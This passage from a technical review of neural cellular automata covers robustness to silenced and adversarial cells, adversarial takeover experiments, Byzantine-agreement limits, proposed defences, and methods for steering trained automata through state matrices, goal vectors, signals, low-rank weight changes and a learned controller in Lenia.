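To test fault tolerance, the team silenced 5%, 10% or 15% of the real bricks at random, with five runs for each object and level. Most objects kept a high accuracy at 5%, and the plane and boat lost little even at 15%. The guitar was much more fragile. At 5%, only about one of its 26 bricks fails, but if that brick is in the neck, the two ends can no longer communicate. The guitar therefore has several single points of failure, although Risi, the study's senior author, has remarked that local self-organisation has none. Removing a central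 controller does not help if all messages between two parts have to pass through the same brick. The failed bricks sent nothing, so these tests covered missing information but not false labels.

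## Testing a collective that contains corrupted cells

Unlike a silenced brick, a corrupted cell can give its neighbours misleading numbers as input. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* on two working collectives, the digit classifier and the growing lizard. They replaced some cells with adversarial ones to try to make the remaining host cells produce a different result.

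### How to train an adversarial cell

The researchers froze the host rule f<sub>φ</sub> and trained a second network f<sub>ψ</sub> with the same architecture, starting from random parameters. If a<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an adversarial cell and 0 for a host cell, one update of the mixed grid is

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = s<sub>i</sub>(t) + m<sub>i</sub>[(1 − a<sub>i</sub>) f<sub>φ</sub>(N<sub>i</sub>(t)) + a<sub>i</sub> f<sub>ψ</sub>(N<sub>i</sub>(t))]

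where m<sub>i</sub> is the random on-off factor. Training changes only ψ. An adversarial cell can't alter the host's parameters or write into a host cell's channels. It can only change its own state, which its neighbours read at the next step.

Backpropagation through time still runs through the frozen host. It computes how a change in ψ alters an adversarial cell's state, how that state alters the next update of neighboring host cells, and so on to the final error. The attacker therefore needs the host's parameters, or at least a good copy of them.

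### One or two cells in a digit

In the digit experiment, the adversarial cells had to make the collective label every digit an 8. During training, 10% of the cells were adversarial. The attack converged in as few as 2,000 training steps, about a hundredth as many as the original classifier needed.

In the demonstration, the host cells ran alone for 200 steps. The researchers then added the adversarial cells and removed them after another 200 steps. Most digits returned to the correct label, though some did not. The adversarial cells usually have to keep sending their signals, because the host cells otherwise correct themselves.

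The attack often worked even when only 1% of the cells were adversarial, which is one or two cells in a typical MNIST digit of roughly 100 to 150 living cells. Randazzo and colleagues show examples but don't report a success rate, so it is unclear how often such a small attack succeeds.

Most host cells in these attacks have no adversarial neighbours. If each cell has a 1% chance of being adversarial, the chance that a host cell with eight living neighbours has no adversarial ones is 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or 92%. The false label therefore spreads mainly through host cells, which follow their original rule and pass on what they receive.

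### The lizard resists better

For the lizard, the researchers trained adversarial cells to produce two new targets, a lizard without a tail and a red lizard. For the tailless target, each cell outside the tail had a 10% chance of being adversarial, and the tail contained none. Depending on the random placement of the adversarial cells, the tail disappeared, the tail only shrank, or the whole pattern became unstable. Training also took many more steps than for the digits.

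With 10% adversarial cells, the attempt to turn the lizard red failed completely. The researchers raised the share until they found an attack that worked, at 60%. Adversarial cells then make up most of the picture, so a red lizard is weak evidence that they influence the others. The researchers therefore hid the adversarial cells at step 500 and found that a handful of the remaining host cells had turned red. The pattern became very unstable when it ran for longer than in training, and it was also unstable with only 20% to 30% adversarial cells.

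### Why digits are easier to mislead

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each host learned to do. When a 1 changes into a 7, only signals from the top of the digit can correct the cells in the lower stroke. The digit rule therefore has to let distant information override a cell's current label, whereas lizard cells never had to become part of a different picture.

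A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each cell in a long line holds a number and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average. The mean of its two neighbours has the weight 1 − w, and its own fixed evidence, which is 0, has the weight w. One corrupted cell always holds 1. At a distance of d cells from it, the others settle at r<sup>d</sup>, where

r = (1 − √(1 − (1 − w)²)) / (1 − w)

| Weight w of a cell's own evidence | Cells on each side that end above 0.5 |
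|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 15 |
| 0 | all |

A single corrupted cell can convert the whole line if the others rely only on their neighbours. In the stroke that a 1 and a 7 share, a cell's surroundings don't show which digit it belongs to, so a rule that handles this case needs something like a small w.

The explanation is plausible, but other differences between the two experiments could also matter. The digit cells already had an output for the label 8, while the original lizard contains no red. Digits also consist of narrow strokes, where one cell can affect most of the signals that pass, while signals can take many routes through the lizard's body. The two hosts also use different filters and numbers of parameters.

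The lizard results show that readiness to change cannot be the only factor. With 10% adversarial cells in both cases, the same host partly lost its tail but kept its colour, possibly because a growing lizard passes through stages without a tail but is never red.

The researchers also predicted that growing models trained on several patterns would be easier to attack. Two results from experiments without adversarial cells fit this prediction. The two-colour gecko healed in the wrong colour, and the multi-texture automata filled holes with the wrong texture. A direct test would be to train two digit classifiers with the same architecture, one on digits that change during a run and one on digits that stay the same, and attack both with the same number of adversarial cells.

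### Adversarial cells that spread

The adversarial cells in these experiments stayed where the researchers put them. In *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*, Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues (2022) let adversarial cells spread, so that a small group could replace the whole organism.

The model gives every cell two opacity channels, one for each rule. A cell belongs to the host if the first is above 0.1 and to the adversary if the second is, and it can't belong to both. New cells can grow only next to mature cells of the same type. If an empty place borders mature cells of both types, it follows the average of the two rules.

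Two restrictions stop adversarial cells from winning easily. Of the two opacity channels, each rule can change only its own, so adversarial cells can't kill host cells by setting their opacity to zero. They have to change the other channels so that the host rule lowers its own opacity. Cells also perceive only the sum of the two opacities, so opacity doesn't reveal a neighbour's type, though the hidden channels could still carry this information.

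At first, the adversarial cells never took over. Training rewarded only the final picture, and replacing host cells did not improve it enough. The team added a penalty for surviving host cells, but this created a new problem, since the adversarial cells then sacrificed the picture to spread faster. Measuring the error only after a long wait might have rewarded them for destroying the picture and rebuilding it in time. The final loss therefore adds up both terms over a range of steps:

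L = Σ<sub>n</sub> [λ<sub>1</sub>(n) L<sub>target</sub>(n) + λ<sub>2</sub>(n) N<sub>old</sub>(n)]

Here L<sub>target</sub> is the error against the new picture, N<sub>old</sub> is the number of host cells, and the two weights λ change with the step n. A count of cells has no useful gradient, so the program replaces N<sub>old</sub> with the sum of the host's opacity channel.

The attack began at step 60 with a two-by-two patch at a random place in a stable pattern. From these four cells, the adversary turned a green lizard red, removed a lizard's tail and changed a bug into a butterfly. Training from a patch was harder than training from scattered cells. However, rules trained on a patch generalised well to scattered cells, but not vice versa.

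These takeovers are consistent with the earlier failure to turn the lizard red, because the red cells after a takeover are adversarial cells that have replaced the host, and the host rule never has to produce red. Experimenters should therefore report the number of surviving host cells separately from how those cells behave.

Cavuoti and colleagues also tried to rescue patterns that decay because their rules were trained only from the seed. They again injected the adversarial cells at step 60. These cells had to replace the host and then hold the picture steady.

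| Pattern | Approximate step of decay | Steps left for the takeover | Adversarial cells at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 200 | 140 | A three-by-three patch |
| Firework | 140 | 80 | About 50% of all cells |
| Butterfly | 120 | 60 | 3% of all cells |

The team suggests that fewer adversarial cells are needed when the pattern takes longer to decay. The lizard fits this, but the butterfly takes less time to decay than the firework and needed far fewer adversarial cells. The way each pattern decays probably explains the results better. The butterfly vanishes, and the adversarial cells took over just as it vanished, while the firework explodes and its host cells spread. With only three patterns, the experiment can't separate the effect of how long a pattern takes to decay from the effect of how it decays.

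### How different the adversary's weights have to be

An adversarial rule trained from random parameters can end up very different from the host rule. Cavuoti and colleagues therefore looked for small changes by writing the new weights as w<sub>new</sub> = w<sub>old</sub> + Δw and adding a penalty on the size of Δw:

L = L<sub>target</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>N<sub>old</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>|Δw|²

They trained adversaries to turn the lizard red, starting from either the host's weights or random ones, with λ<sub>2</sub> set to 0.01 or 0. They trained until the loss fell below 0.01, at which point they could no longer see a difference between the result and the target.

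They measured the length of Δw and the cosine similarity between the old and new weights. The cosine is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 for two unrelated random lists of this length. If Δw is at right angles to the old weights and a tenth as long, the cosine is still 0.995.

With the penalty, training found successful adversaries with parameters close to the host's, even when it started from random weights. The team concludes that a small change in the parameters can turn a host cell into an adversarial one. The required change was larger when fewer cells were adversarial at the start.

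An exact comparison with the original weights would reveal any change, but a check that allows for small differences, such as those from rounding, might miss this kind of adversary.

### What the attacks assume

Both studies give the attacker large advantages. The attacker can be trained over thousands of runs against the host, using gradients computed through it, while the host's parameters stay fixed. The host was also trained without adversarial cells, so its good results on damage and changing digits are weak evidence that it can resist a rule that exploits its weaknesses.

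The attacks on digits were weaker than they could have been because they placed the adversarial cells at random. Randazzo and colleagues point to research on influence maximisation, which looks for the members of a network whose conversion would affect the most others. Finding the best set is often computationally hard, but an attacker only needs a good one. In a narrow digit, an adversarial cell in the middle of a stroke may do more harm than one at the tip, just as a failed brick in the guitar's neck does.

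Successful attacks are therefore more conclusive than failed ones. If corrupting one or two cells causes a digit to be misclassified, then the attack needs no more than that. The failure to turn the lizard red with 10% of cells corrupted shows only that this training method found no attack, and another method or placement might succeed.

### Comparison with the Byzantine generals

Computer scientists had studied corrupted members of a group long before NCAs existed. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of the generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants have to follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it has to be the commander's order. With ordinary messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so a group with m traitors needs at least 3m + 1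 members.

Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a loyal lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. The loyal lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying, and has to obey the commander, who may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and sent two loyal lieutenants opposite orders, one will attack and the other will retreat. Four generals can tolerate one traitor if the lieutenants tell each other what orders they received, and each follows the majority among their own order and the two reported by the others.

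For a digit with 120 cells, this bound would allow 39 traitors, many more than the one or two that can mislead the classifier. But the bound describes what a purpose-built procedure can achieve under favourable conditions, which the digit cells do not meet.

| | Byzantine generals | Cells in an NCA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can communicate | Every pair of generals | Immediate neighbours only |
| Source of a message | Always known | Often lost when filters combine neighbours |
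| Rule of the honest members | Designed to withstand traitors | Trained without adversarial cells |
| Behaviour of the corrupted members | Anything at all | One trained network |
| Required result | Guaranteed agreement in every case | A correct result in most test runs |

The fixed filters in the growing models reduce nine cells to three numbers per channel, so a cell can't identify which neighbour sent an unusual value. In the Byzantine generals problem, unforgeable signatures let loyal generals agree despite any number of traitors, but NCA cells have no such signatures.

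The limits also depend on timing. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) recounts that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system with even one faulty member. That result assumes that messages can be delayed for any length of time. NCA cells skip updates at random, but their current states are always readable, so the result does not apply to them directly.

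The network's shape is a more relevant limit. *On Byzantine Broadcast in Loosely Connected Networks* (Maurer and Tixeuil, 2012) cites a proof that agreement despite k traitors requires a network that stays connected after losing any 2k members. If a digit's stroke is two cells wide at some point, removing those two cells can cut the digit in two. The digit then fails the condition for even one traitor, so no rule could guarantee agreement under the theorem's assumptions, though a rule might still succeed against most adversaries.

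Maurer and Tixeuil designed a protocol for sparse networks whose protection against false messages depends on the distance between corrupted nodes rather than their share of the network. A node that does not receive a message directly from its source accepts it only after a second node that has accepted the message confirms it. The confirmation must travel at most H steps and avoid the neighbour that delivered the message. A corrupted node therefore needs another one nearby to get a false message accepted, and if all corrupted nodes are at least H + 2 steps from each other, no uncorrupted node accepts one.

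On a four-neighbour grid that wraps around at the edges, with H = 2, every honest node receives the true message if the traitors are at least five steps apart. At this spacing, the 13-node diamonds centred on each traitor don't overlap, so up to one node in 13 (7.7%) could be corrupt. But two adjacent traitors remove the guarantee on a grid of any size.

*A Scalable Byzantine Grid* (2012) describes another protocol, which tolerates more traitors as a four-neighbour grid grows, wherever they are placed, because it requires reliable communication only for a constant fraction of the honest nodes. Local communication therefore does not have to let one member mislead a large group, but both protocols depend on message-checking rules that the digit cells never learned. They also start from an honest source that has the answer, while in a digit the evidence is spread over all the cells.

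### Possible defences

No work published up to 2026 appears to include a host rule trained to resist adversarial cells. Most robustness tests cover easier cases. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), whose cells run learned circuits of logic gates, a pattern survived after the experimenters permanently disabled a large portion of the cells. Like the silenced bricks, the disabled cells sent no false signals.

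Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial cells. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, noise during testing improved results on every benchmark. But independent random errors partly cancel out, while an adversarial cell can push in the same direction at every step. If nothing corrected them, 100 random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 would typically add up to about 0.2, while 100 pushes of 0.02 in one direction would add up to 2. Singh's training with mixed languages made cells more tolerant of misread messages, but those cells were not designed to impose an answer.

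Stovold's identity layer is closer to a defence because it helped neighbouring organisms keep their shape. But the second organism ran the same rule and was not trained to attack. An adversarial cell could also copy the expected identity value, since nothing protects the identity channel from forgery.

In newer work on competition, the host learns too. In Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, several NCAs share a grid and keep learning by gradient descent as they compete to grow. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) describes how this competition works. Each cell's state has attack, defence and hidden channels. Every rule active at a location proposes a change, and the program applies a blend of these proposals, with weights computed from the rules' strengths. Sakana AI reports that territorial defence, cycles and spontaneous cooperation emerged. This shows that rules can adapt to opponents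 during a run, but they defend territory rather than a correct shared answer.

The same idea could make a digit classifier more robust:

1. Freeze the host and train an adversarial rule against it.
2. Freeze the adversarial rule and train the host to keep the correct label while it is present.
3. Repeat both steps, keeping earlier adversaries in the training mix.
4. Freeze the final host and train several new adversaries against it for the test.

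The last step is essential because a host may resist only the adversaries it was trained against. It also takes little compute if the earlier ratio holds, with an attack needing about 1% as many training steps as the host. The test should vary the number and position of the adversarial cells, and measure accuracy and total agreement among the host cells alone. Repeating the runs with the same cells silenced or filled with random noise would show how much of the damage comes from the adversary's training.

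Cells could also combine their neighbours' signals differently, for example by taking the median, which Lamport and colleagues mention as an alternative to a majority vote. If seven neighbours hold values of 0.1 or 0.2 and an adversarial one holds 100, the mean is about 12.6, but the median stays between 0.1 and 0.2. The median limits the effect of extreme values, but not of plausible false ones. It also offers little protection in a thin stroke, where a cell has only two living neighbours.

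Any such defence could also make the classifier less responsive. Randazzo and colleagues describe a trade-off between checking messages and staying flexible enough to respond to new situations. The simple model above has the same trade-off, since a larger w makes cells less sensitive to a corrupted neighbour but also to correct information about a distant part of the digit. Each attack test therefore needs to be paired with a test in which the digit really changes, with adversarial cells present in some runs and absent in others.

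## Steering a trained collective from outside

Adversarial attacks change a collective by replacing some of its cells. An experimenter who controls the whole simulation can also redirect the existing cells. Researchers have tried this in four ways: altering the numbers in every living cell, sending the cells a signal, adjusting the weights of the shared rule, and disturbing small regions at chosen moments. These methods differ in the access they require and in what happens after the experimenter stops.

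### Multiplying every cell's state by a matrix

The lizard that stayed green with 10% adversarial cells was easier to change through its states. In the second half of *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, the researchers kept the lizard's rule frozen. At every step, they multiplied the list of sixteen numbers in each living cell by the same matrix:

s<sub>i</sub> ← A s<sub>i</sub>

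A is a symmetric 16×16 matrix, so it has 136 independent entries. It starts as the identity matrix I, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it until the lizard matches a new target. The program also keeps all state values between −3 and 3. Training A requires the rule's parameters, and using it requires write access to every living cell.

Repeatedly multiplying a channel's value by a number below one brings it close to zero, which switches the channel off. Adding a fixed list of numbers to each state would be simpler but could not do this reliably, because the addition would keep pushing the value in one direction unless the rule cancelled it at exactly zero.

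The researchers chose a symmetric matrix because its strength is easy to vary. Any such matrix can be written as A = QΛQ<sup>T</sup>. The columns of Q are directions at right angles to each other in the space of cell states, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the factor by which A stretches or shrinks the state along each of them. A factor of 1 has no effect, so the perturbation consists of D = Λ − I. Multiplying D by a number k gives

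A<sub>k</sub> = Q(kD + I)Q<sup>T</sup> = k(A − I) + I = kA + (1 − k)I

because QDQ<sup>T</sup> = A − I and QQ<sup>T</sup> = I. The full perturbation has k = 1, no perturbation has k = 0, and a negative k reverses the effect.

Suppose a cell has only two channels and A has the rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). This matrix preserves the average of the two channels and multiplies their difference by 0.9, so it turns (0.8, 0.4) into (0.78, 0.42). With k = −1, the rows become (1.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 1.05). The difference grows by 10%, so (0.8, 0.4) becomes (0.82, 0.38).

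The update rule counteracts these changes. Suppose it normally keeps the difference at 0.4 and, before each multiplication, reduces any deviation from 0.4 by a tenth.

| k | Factor applied to the difference at each step | Where the difference settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| −1.2 | 1.12 | It grows without limit |

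The real lizard behaved much like this example. With the matrix trained to remove its tail, the tail became more complete as k fell from 1 to 0, and a negative k made it longer than normal. At more extreme values of k, the pattern became unstable and eventually grew without bound. Limiting the state values does not prevent this growth, because the number of living cells can still increase.

The researchers successfully trained matrices for six targets, including red and blue lizards and lizards with missing limbs. The matrices worked on both a seed and a fully grown lizard. When the researchers stopped the perturbation at step 500, the original pattern returned, and when they resumed it at step 1,000, the change came back. No change lasted after the perturbation stopped, which the researchers attribute partly to the lizard's ability to regenerate.

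The headless target was the least successful. Its matrix also removed other details, such as the white colouring on the lizard's back. The researchers suspect this happened because one combination of channels carries both the head and the colouring.

Two trained matrices, A and B, can also act together:

C = k<sub>A</sub>A + k<sub>B</sub>B + (1 − k<sub>A</sub> − k<sub>B</sub>)I

If A and B share the directions Q, this adds their effects along each direction. Separately trained matrices generally don't, so side effects are likely. Combining the tailless and legless perturbations largely produced the intended lizard, but it drifted vertically across the grid. This happened both when the two strengths added up to one and when both perturbations were at full strength.

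### Giving every cell a goal

Adding a constant to the states can work if the rule learns to use it. Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022), in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, trained an update rule together with a second network, the goal encoder. The encoder turns a goal g, such as "move left", into a list of numbers e(g). At every step, the program adds this list to the hidden channels h<sub>i</sub> of every living cell:

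h<sub>i</sub> ← h<sub>i</sub> + e(g)

The rule can learn to counteract the constant push where necessary, and the program keeps all values between −10 and 10. The rule has 10,167 parameters, and the encoder has 1,888 in the first experiment and 160 in the second.

In the first experiment, the goals were ten emojis. Training paired stored states with randomly chosen goals, so the cells often had to turn one emoji into another. The trained automaton could change any of the ten into any other and keep the result stable. An encoder that took the target picture itself as input produced sharper images but needed more than 100,000 extra parameters.

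The second experiment used a salamander that could stay in place or move in four directions. It was trained on a grid 64 cells wide, with a target that moved one pixel every eight steps. In the test, a person steered the salamander around a grid 192 cells wide, and it kept its shape for thousands of steps despite frequent changes of direction.

Sudhakaran and colleagues trained the movement model with every cell updating at every step, then lowered the update probability. At 75%, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25% to 50%, it moved only slightly in the right directions and lost part of its shape. They interpret this as robustness when only some cells receive the goal. But a cell that skips one step can update at the next, so the test does not show what would happen if the same cells never received the goal.

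### Signalling a single cell

The goal encoder acts on all living cells at every step. Stovold (2023), in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, sent a signal to one cell for one step. He gave each cell a seventeenth channel, normally set to 0, which the rule can read but not change. Setting it to 1 in one cell should make the whole organism switch between green and red. Because the channel returns to 0 at the next step, the cells have to spread the signal and maintain the new colour themselves.

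Stovold adapted the damage procedure to train organisms to change colour on a signal. Some stored organisms received a signal instead of a wound, and their target changed to the other colour. In an early version, the organism turned from green to red and back again, but then stopped responding. It looked the same as when it was first green, but its hidden state must have been different. Sending several signals to the same stored organism during training solved the problem. The resulting hearts and geckos could switch colour repeatedly, up to 28 times in informal tests.

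The signal's location also mattered. During training, it varied within a small region. Signals outside that region usually took longer to work, and those too far away had no effect. An experimenter therefore has to send the signal to a suitable cell, but does not need access to the weights once training is complete.

### Codes and private memory

An experimenter can also give the instruction at the start by writing a code into the seed. In another of Stovold's experiments, four channels of the seed determined which legs a gecko would have, and a single rule grew all sixteen combinations. He then cut legs off geckos whose seeds specified all four legs. The geckos healed within 40 to 50 steps, but often into a different variant. Apparently the cells had not retained the code and relied on the shape that remained.

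Intermediate codes are also unreliable. When 0 stood for a small heart and 1 for a large one, a code of 0.5 produced a medium heart, although training had never included that size. The same method failed to produce a rotation halfway between two orientations, and a seed coded for both green and blue grew into a purplish gecko. In *Multi-Texture Synthesis through Signal Responsive Neural Cellular Automata*, blends of textures became less stable and less predictable when more than one channel of the code had an intermediate value.

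Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025), in *EngramNCA*, protected the code by storing it in private channels. Each cell has four visible channels v<sub>i</sub>, four public hidden channels h<sub>i</sub> and eight private "gene" channels g<sub>i</sub>. A cell can read its own genes but not those of its neighbours. Two networks update the cell in turn:

[v<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i</sub>] ← [v<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i</sub>] + φ(P<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>i</sub>)

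g<sub>i</sub> ← g<sub>i</sub> + ψ(P<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>i</sub>)

P<sub>i</sub> contains the cell's perception of the public channels around it. The first network, GeneCA, grows the visible pattern and cannot change the genes. The second, GenePropCA, can change only the genes.

Guichard and colleagues first trained GeneCA to grow a square, a circle or a triangle, depending on the code in the seed. At this stage the code stayed in the seed cell, which could influence other cells only through its public channels. Several shapes could grow on one grid and remain stable. When their seeds were close together, the shapes stayed largely distinct, though shapes of different kinds sometimes mixed colours where they met.

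The researchers then trained a new GeneCA on parts of a lizard, froze it, and trained GenePropCA to assemble the whole animal. Starting from a torso, GenePropCA changed the genes so that limbs, a tail and a head appeared. Once the lizard was complete, the researchers switched GenePropCA off and GeneCA alone maintained the shape, so the added parts didn't depend on continued changes to the genes. However, a lizard built from simple polygons grew only from the exact seed used to train GenePropCA.

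A moving pattern was a harder test. The automaton had to imitate 500 video frames of a glider from Lenia, a cellular automaton with continuous values. The pattern produced by an ordinary NCA with the same total number of parameters eventually broke up. EngramNCA did not reproduce the glider exactly, but its version stayed stable beyond frame 500.

Guichard and colleagues judged these results mainly by eye, but they did measure how private channels affected performance. In a preliminary lizard experiment, making four channels private had no clear effect on training. With more private channels, both the picture and its regrowth after damage got worse. Each setting had only one training run.

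An experimenter can also encode instructions across the whole starting grid. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (2026), a second network generates a starting pattern from the cells' coordinates and is trained together with the update rule. The resulting system was more robust and could encode more patterns than purely self-organising versions. The effective starting patterns pushed growth in a direction that made the target easier to reach, and were not just rough copies of it.

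### Changing the weights of the shared rule

All these codes and signals change the information that cells receive. A change to the weights alters how every cell responds to that information. *On Growth and Form, and Function* tests how small this change can be, using low-rank adaptation, a common method for adjusting large language models. The method freezes a layer's weight matrix W<sub>0</sub> and adds the product of two thin matrices:

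W = W<sub>0</sub> + βUV

U has r columns and V has r rows, where r is the rank, and β sets the strength of the change. With r = 1, U is a single column and V is a single row, so 192 numbers determine all 9,216 changes in a 96×96 layer. The automaton has 12,416 parameters in two layers, and a rank-one change to both layers requires 320 numbers, or 2.6% of the parameter count.

The researchers trained two rank-one changes on a fish emoji 37 pixels square, one to control its width and the other its height. The targets combined five widths and five heights, from 25 to 49 pixels. If d<sub>x</sub> and d<sub>y</sub> are the desired width and height relative to the original, the change in the weights is

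ΔW = β<sub>0</sub>[log(d<sub>x</sub>) U<sub>x</sub>V<sub>x</sub> + log(d<sub>y</sub>) U<sub>y</sub>V<sub>y</sub>]

The logarithm is zero at the original size, and doubling and halving the size change it by equal and opposite amounts. The modified rules grew all 25 versions of the fish. They also generalised well to new sizes when tested on widths and heights from 15 to 57 pixels, with 16 runs for each combination.

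The width and height controls, trained only on the fish, also resized every other emoji tested, including a lizard and a fire extinguisher, and largely preserved their details. The researchers had trained one shared set of weights for 120 emojis, including the fish, plus a separate rank-16 change for each emoji.

This transfer depends on the shared weights. Separately trained automata can grow the same picture with their hidden channels in a different order, so a weight change that resizes one automaton could alter unrelated connections in another.

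The researchers then froze the shared weights and trained about 25,000 adapters (changes to those weights) for emojis in the styles of nine suppliers. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most, they found two directions that correlated with width and height (about −0.7 each). The difference between the average weights for one emoji style and those for all the others gave a weight change that added the style's dark outline. A similar calculation gave a change that split patterns symmetrically in two.

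These discovered controls had more side effects than the trained ones. The width and height directions also changed brightness, and the outline control made the picture smaller. The discovered size directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the trained ones, so very different weight changes can have the same visible effect.

The method did not provide a similar control for repair. A low-rank change trained with damage did not make a non-regenerating rule much better at healing. Training a regenerating adapter directly from the shared weights did improve repair for one emoji. But adding the difference between this adapter and the ordinary one to the weights for another emoji produced a largely dysfunctional result.

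### Disturbing a few cells during the run

A controller can leave the rule unchanged and intervene only when necessary. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, trained a learning agent called CARL to do this in Lenia. Lenia is not an NCA, because it uses a formula with adjustable parameters where an NCA has a trained network:

X ← clip(X + 0.1 φ(K ∗ X))

φ(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

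X is the grid of cell values, and clip keeps each value between 0 and 1. K ∗ X gives each cell u, a weighted average of the values in a disk around it. The cell's value rises if u is within about 1.18σ of μ and falls otherwise. Some parameter settings support solitons, which are compact patterns that persist and often glide across the grid.

Small disturbances can have very different effects on a soliton. Cvjetko and colleagues added random patches to a gliding soliton. Depending on the random values, the soliton turned, dissolved, spread over the whole grid or became a different stable soliton.

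At each step, CARL can raise or lower all values within five cells of a chosen point by 0.3, or do nothing. Its input includes the last four states of the grid, the goal, the penalty for acting and Lenia's parameters. It learns by trial and error from a reward, so training requires a simulator but no gradients through the automaton's rule.

In the first task, CARL received a reward for keeping the sum of all cell values near a target and a penalty for each intervention. A pattern that maintains itself is often the way to stay near the target with the fewest interventions. After 150 steps, the experimenters let the automaton run for another 5,000 without CARL. They counted a soliton if the grid was not empty and its total was below 10% of the maximum. Across 85 parameter settings, CARL produced solitons more often than random interventions or simple methods that only corrected the total.

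A second agent learned to steer existing solitons. The researchers trained it on 24 solitons and on goal directions from two opposite quarters of the circle, then tested it on 24 other solitons and the remaining directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the soliton's direction of movement and the goal direction, averaged over 200 steps and 128 runs. A perfect match scores 1, and movement at right angles to the goal scores 0.

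| | Directions used in training | New directions |
|---|---|---|
| Solitons used in training | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| New solitons | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A constant error of 24 degrees would give a score of 0.91, and one of about 40 degrees would give 0.76. The agent had little difficulty with new solitons but more with new directions. Lenia's formula does not favour any direction, so the weaker results probably come from gaps in what the agent learned. The agent typically redirected a soliton with a brief disturbance and then let it continue on its own.

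People also used the agent to guide solitons through a maze by changing the desired direction during the run, although it had never been trained with changing goals. Some solitons broke up or exploded when they hit a wall, and the agent generally could not repair them. A high penalty for acting could also make the agent intervene too rarely to preserve a disturbed soliton's shape.

Cvjetko and colleagues point out that Lenia is unusually easy to control because the agent can observe everything, the rule is deterministic and the possible actions are simple. Most NCAs have hidden channels and random updates. A regenerating NCA might also repair a small disturbance before the disturbance could redirect the pattern, so CARL's scores do not predict how well the method would work on such an NCA.

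### Reliability, side effects and reversibility

The evidence of reliability is strongest for CARL's steering and the low-rank size controls, because the researchers tested them on many runs and on cases outside the training set. The results for state matrices, goal vectors and single-cell signals come mainly from example runs, so they show that control is possible but not how often it succeeds.

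| What the experimenter changes | Access needed after training | Known side effects or failures | When control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cell states, by a matrix | Every living cell at every step | Lost markings, drift, unbounded growth | The original pattern returns |
| Goal vector | Every living cell at every step | Loss of shape when many cells skip updates | Unclear, because training always supplies a goal |
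| Signal to one cell | One suitable cell for one step | No response to signals too far away | The new colour stays until the next signal |
| Weights | The rule in every cell | Changes in brightness or size | The original rule returns, but its effect on an already altered pattern is unclear |
| Small regions during the run | The full grid to observe, a few cells to change | Disrupted solitons that the agent can't repair | A redirected soliton keeps its new direction |

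Whether a change lasts depends largely on the attractors of the rule that remains after the intervention. The lizard's rule was trained to restore one pattern, so it undoes the effect of a matrix perturbation as soon as the perturbation stops. Stovold's rule was trained to maintain both colours, and a soliton is about equally stable in any direction. In these last two cases, a brief intervention only has to move the system from one stable state to another.

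Experimenters should test separately whether a lasting change can be reversed. They should switch the same organism back and forth many times, because Stovold's early model stopped responding after two signals.

A fair comparison would apply all four methods to the same task, such as turning a grown lizard red and then green again. The signal methods need a specially trained rule, so the other methods should be tested on that rule as well as on an ordinary one. As in the repair test, each method needs at least ten independently trained models. The experimenter should measure colour and shape separately during control, 1,000 steps after control ends, and after each reversal. Wounding the lizard at the end would show whether it can still repair itself and whether it heals in the right colour.

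## Controlling robot bodies with one shared rule

The goal-guided salamander moved because its training target moved, but a robot's movement depends on how its motors interact with the ground, water or air. Nobody can therefore specify in advance what each part should do at each moment. One solution is to put a copy of one small network in every module of the body. Each copy reads its own sensors and its neighbours' messages, then sets its motor and sends new messages. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of networks built from repeated parts, treats many such controllers as close relatives of NCAs.

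### Learning from what the body achieves

One step of module i is

(a<sub>i</sub>, m<sub>i</sub>) = f<sub>φ</sub>(o<sub>i</sub>, M<sub>i</sub>)

where o<sub>i</sub> is what its sensors measure, M<sub>i</sub> is the set of incoming messages, a<sub>i</sub> is the motor command and m<sub>i</sub> is the outgoing message. Reinforcement learning looks for the φ that maximises the expected total reward,

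J(φ) = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup>r<sub>t</sub>]

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at time t, such as the distance covered, and γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

When an NCA learns a picture, every cell has a target colour, so the error can be measured cell by cell. The reward for a robot is a single number for the whole body. If one leg pushes well but the other trips, both get the same low score. Reinforcement learning and evolution can both use this reward without gradients through the physics. Reinforcement learning tries out actions and makes the more successful ones more likely, while evolution selects the rules whose bodies perform best.

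### Balancing a pole with a grid of cells

In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. *Towards self-organized control* (Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues, 2021) used a 32×32 grid of cells as the controller. Eight input cells receive sensor readings, two each for the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and its angular velocity. Two output cells near the centre estimate the value of pushing left and of pushing right. The remaining cells carry information between the input and output cells. The shared rule has 1,854 parameters.

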